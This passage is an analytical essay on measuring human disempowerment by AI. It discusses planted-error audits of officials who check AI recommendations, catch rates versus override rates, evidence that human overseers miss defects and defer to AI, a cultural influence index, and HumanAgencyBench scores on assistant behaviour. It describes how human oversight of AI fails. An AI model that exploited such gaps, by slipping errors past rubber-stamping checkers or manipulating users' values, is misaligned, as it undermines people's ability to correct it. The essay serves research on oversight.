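David Krueger, in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone had AI write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be pleased to have so much useful work done for them. Krueger suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews. Two programmers might both have AI write every line, but one could explain and change any part of the program while the other had no idea why it worked.

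Krueger also proposes more direct signs of disempowerment, such as people becoming less able to predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, whereas someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results is closer to a curator. The city could test this by asking councillors to predict what the drafting system would produce for a given request, then comparing their predictions with the actual draft.

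Councillors who do badly on this prediction test cannot be steering the system very precisely. Doing well is much weaker evidence of control, because people can often predict things they cannot change, as prisoners can predict when the guards will lock their cells. The unresponsive system, which ignores every instruction, would be one of the easiest to predict.

It is also easy to ask people whether they feel disempowered, but those who have lowered their expectations, like the widows in Sen's example, may report no loss. Questions about events are likely to work better than questions about feelings. The city could ask residents when they last tried to change an AI system's decision, how long it took and what happened. It would also need to ask those who never tried why they didn't.

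### An audit with planted errors

Krueger's most practical proposal is to find out whether people are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to reject.

Suppose a housing official checks an AI system's recommendations about who should get which flat. Auditors give her 100 recommendations and plant an obvious error in 20 of them, such as a one-bedroom flat for a family of five. She rejects 4 of those 20 and approves the other 96 recommendations. Her override rate, the share of all recommendations she rejects, is 4%. Her catch rate, the share of planted errors she rejects, is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

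The override rate by itself tells us very little. If there had been only 4 errors in the batch, an override rate of 4% could have been a perfect result. A high rate can be misleading too, as two imaginary colleagues show:

| Official | Errors rejected (of 20) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 80) | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first official | 4 | 0 | 4% | 20% |
| A colleague who rejects at random | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20% |
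| A careful colleague | 18 | 2 | 20% | 90% |

The two colleagues have the same override rate, but one rejects recommendations at random and the other catches nearly every error. Auditors can tell these two apart by their catch rates, but they can't tell the first official from the random one that way, so they also need to know how often each official rejects sound recommendations. Subtracting that rate from the catch rate gives 20 percentage points for the first official, 0 for the random one and 87.5 for the careful one. The result has the same form as Dahl's measure *M*, since it shows how much more likely an official is to reject a recommendation if it contains an error.

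The city can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors get through. If the first official finds 30 genuine errors in a year and usually catches about 20%, there were probably around 150, of which 120 took effect. This assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones. A precise estimate also requires more than 20 planted errors. Catching 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 8% to 42%. With 40 out of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%.

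A low catch rate may mean that the official cannot recognise the errors or that she has no time to look for them. The auditors could test this by giving her a week instead of an afternoon to check a similar batch. If she catches 16 of 20, she can still recognise the errors, and the city could restore her influence by reducing her workload. If she again catches 4, the city will have to train her or hire someone else. RAND's count of decisive coalitions would show none of this, because she is formally part of every decision.

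As noted in one reply to Krueger, such tests tend to cover errors that are easy to think of. Oversight can also fail after someone has spotted a problem, because officials worry about liability or the institution reacts slowly. The auditors should therefore follow each rejected recommendation until somebody corrects it. If an official approves a planted error, they should withdraw it before a family receives the wrong flat. The tests also cover only individual decisions, and an official who catches every mistake in applying the housing rules may still have no say over the rules themselves.

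### How well do people oversee AI?

There is little evidence from real workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is either largely conceptual or studies mostly artificial checking tasks under controlled conditions.

The limited evidence suggests that much depends on human checkers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields. Of these, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In a separate controlled study, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong. Overseers' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the share of defects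 they catch.

The amount of checking that people do is not a good indicator either. Another study cited there compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. If a city switched from the first system to the second, a statistic on human involvement would show a decline because people would review about a quarter less of the work, even though reliability would stay the same.

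Human behaviour can also change after a system is introduced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. Measuring the judges' independence only in the first months would have made a temporary loss look permanent. In a 2020 study, seeing an AI system's wrong answer made dermatologists less accurate, so overseers may do worse with a recommendation than they would alone.

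One remedy is to have officials record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. This would also help with measurement, because the city would know what each official would have decided without the AI. Another remedy is to audit a sample of cases where officials agreed with the system, since any rubber-stamped decisions would be among them.

### An index for culture

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that cultural disempowerment is especially hard to notice because culture shapes what people want, including whether they want to resist. Sahoo therefore proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, which combines four scores between 0 and 1:

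index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

Production is the share of people's attention that goes to content AI did not generate. Selection is the share of decisions about what to publish or promote that people make with "meaningful human oversight", with channels that reach more people counting for more. Participation is the share of people's interaction time that they spend with other people rather than with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-generated culture with the variety of what people in the same country produce. Citizens' assemblies would set the four measures' weights, which add up to 1.

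Each score has a validity problem. The production score counts AI-generated content as a loss of human influence, regardless of who directed the AI. The participation score can fall even when people spend as much time together as before. If someone who spends two hours a day with other people adds an hour with an AI companion, the score drops from 1 to 0.67.

For selection, Sahoo requires a human with the authority to override the algorithm and a documented override rate above a minimum. The housing audit shows why a minimum override rate is a bad rule. An editor could meet a 10% minimum by rejecting every tenth recommendation unread, while a conscientious editor with an excellent system might miss it because few recommendations need rejecting. Sahoo could fix this by replacing the override rate with a catch rate, the share of bad recommendations that the human rejects.

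The diversity score has a moving baseline. It divides the variety of AI output by the variety of human output, both measured as entropy in bits, and caps the result at 1. Suppose human culture has 4 bits of variety and AI culture has 2, which gives a score of 0.5. If people then start to imitate AI and their own output also falls to 2 bits, the score rises to 1, although the culture as a whole has become less varied. Sahoo notes that the baseline would then need recalibrating. Fixing it at its level before AI became common would solve this problem, but ordinary cultural change would then look like damage.

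Any index of this kind can hide a loss, depending on how its scores are weighted. With equal weights, a fall in selection from 0.5 to 0.1 would cancel out a rise in diversity from 0.6 to 1. If selection had a weight of 0.4 and diversity 0.1, the same changes would lower the index by 0.12. Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any single score falls too far within a year, which makes the four separate scores more useful than their total.

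Letting citizens set the weights is reasonable, since the weights express a view about what matters in a culture. But if AI has already shaped what those citizens value, they may give little weight to what they have lost. To address this, Sahoo proposes convening the assemblies before new kinds of AI systems go into use, which would help with future systems but not with those people already use every day.

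### Testing assistants instead of people

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants for behaviour that supports human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. They used an AI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and sent all 3,000 to each of 25 models. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. For example, an assistant lost seven points if it gave a student the full answer when the student had asked only for guidance.

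| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with, say, making money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
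| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

These models are no longer the newest, but the pattern in their results matters for designing indicators. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an average score would not show their main weakness. Scores could also change sharply between generations. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

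A group of 468 people also rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58. Individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. The first figure is reassuring about o3 as a rater, but the second suggests that people have no settled idea of what supporting agency means. For example, an experienced user may prefer an assistant that makes sensible assumptions to one that keeps asking questions.

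Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and advise against treating it as an objective measure of agency. It tests single replies to imaginary users, but most of the influence that worries people like Oberman builds up over many exchanges. More fundamentally, it measures how assistants behave, not what happens to people. A student who insists on working things out for herself may learn a lot from an assistant that scores badly. She may also learn nothing from an assistant that scores well, because she can get her answers from a rival instead.

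### Totals and missing data

Since Dahl defines power as a relation between two parties, an index could have experts rate each pair of groups separately instead of producing a single total for humanity. For example, the experts might assess what technology companies can use to influence a government, which of its decisions the companies can affect, by how much, and what they would have to give up to do so. Such ratings would show power moving between companies, governments, universities and the public. But they would depend on experts' impressions, which is what Dahl disliked about Hunter's survey of Atlanta. They would also miss a general shift of influence from people to AI systems if every group rated consisted of people.

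The public website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's growing influence over economic, cultural and social systems. These are useful as an early warning, but AI's influence can rise without human influence falling by the same amount.

Most of the data needed to answer this question do not exist. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that there are no comparable worldwide data on which tasks people delegate to AI or how often they override it. It therefore uses figures on investment, adoption, industrial robots, electricity use and jobs, and reports them separately because a single index could hide the differences between them.

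Missing data are a bigger problem if the organisations that withhold them differ from the rest. Suppose six of a city's ten departments agree to an audit with planted errors and catch 70% of them on average, while four refuse. The citywide average could be anything from 42%, if the other four catch nothing, to 82%, if they catch everything. Departments that know their staff approve whatever the system recommends have the most reason to refuse, so the true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range. At national level, the security services would be among the least willing to take part, although a loss of human control could matter most there.

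### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Kind of power it tracks | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Workers' leverage over employers | Has many causes besides AI, and may fall years after the leverage has gone |
| AI's share of GDP | None directly; it tracks AI's role in production | Does not show who directs the AI |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Control over money | A nominal approval counts as supervision |
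| Human share of popular content | Influence over culture | Treats AI that people direct as a replacement for them |
| Complexity of legislation | Citizens' ability to understand and contest the law | Can rise without AI, and a simple law can still hand over control |
| Predictability of AI systems | Ability to steer a system | People can predict things they cannot change |
| Self-report | The influence people think they have | Misses people who have lowered their expectations |
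| Override rate | Use of the power to reject AI decisions | Depends on how many errors there are to reject |
| Catch rate for planted errors | Ability to reject bad AI decisions | Covers only the errors the auditors thought of |
| Cultural Human Influence Index | Influence over culture | Rising scores can hide falling ones, and the baseline moves |
| HumanAgencyBench | None directly; it tracks how assistants treat users | Tests assistants, not people |
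| Expert ratings of pairs of groups | One group's power over another | Relies on reputation, and can miss losses that every group shares |
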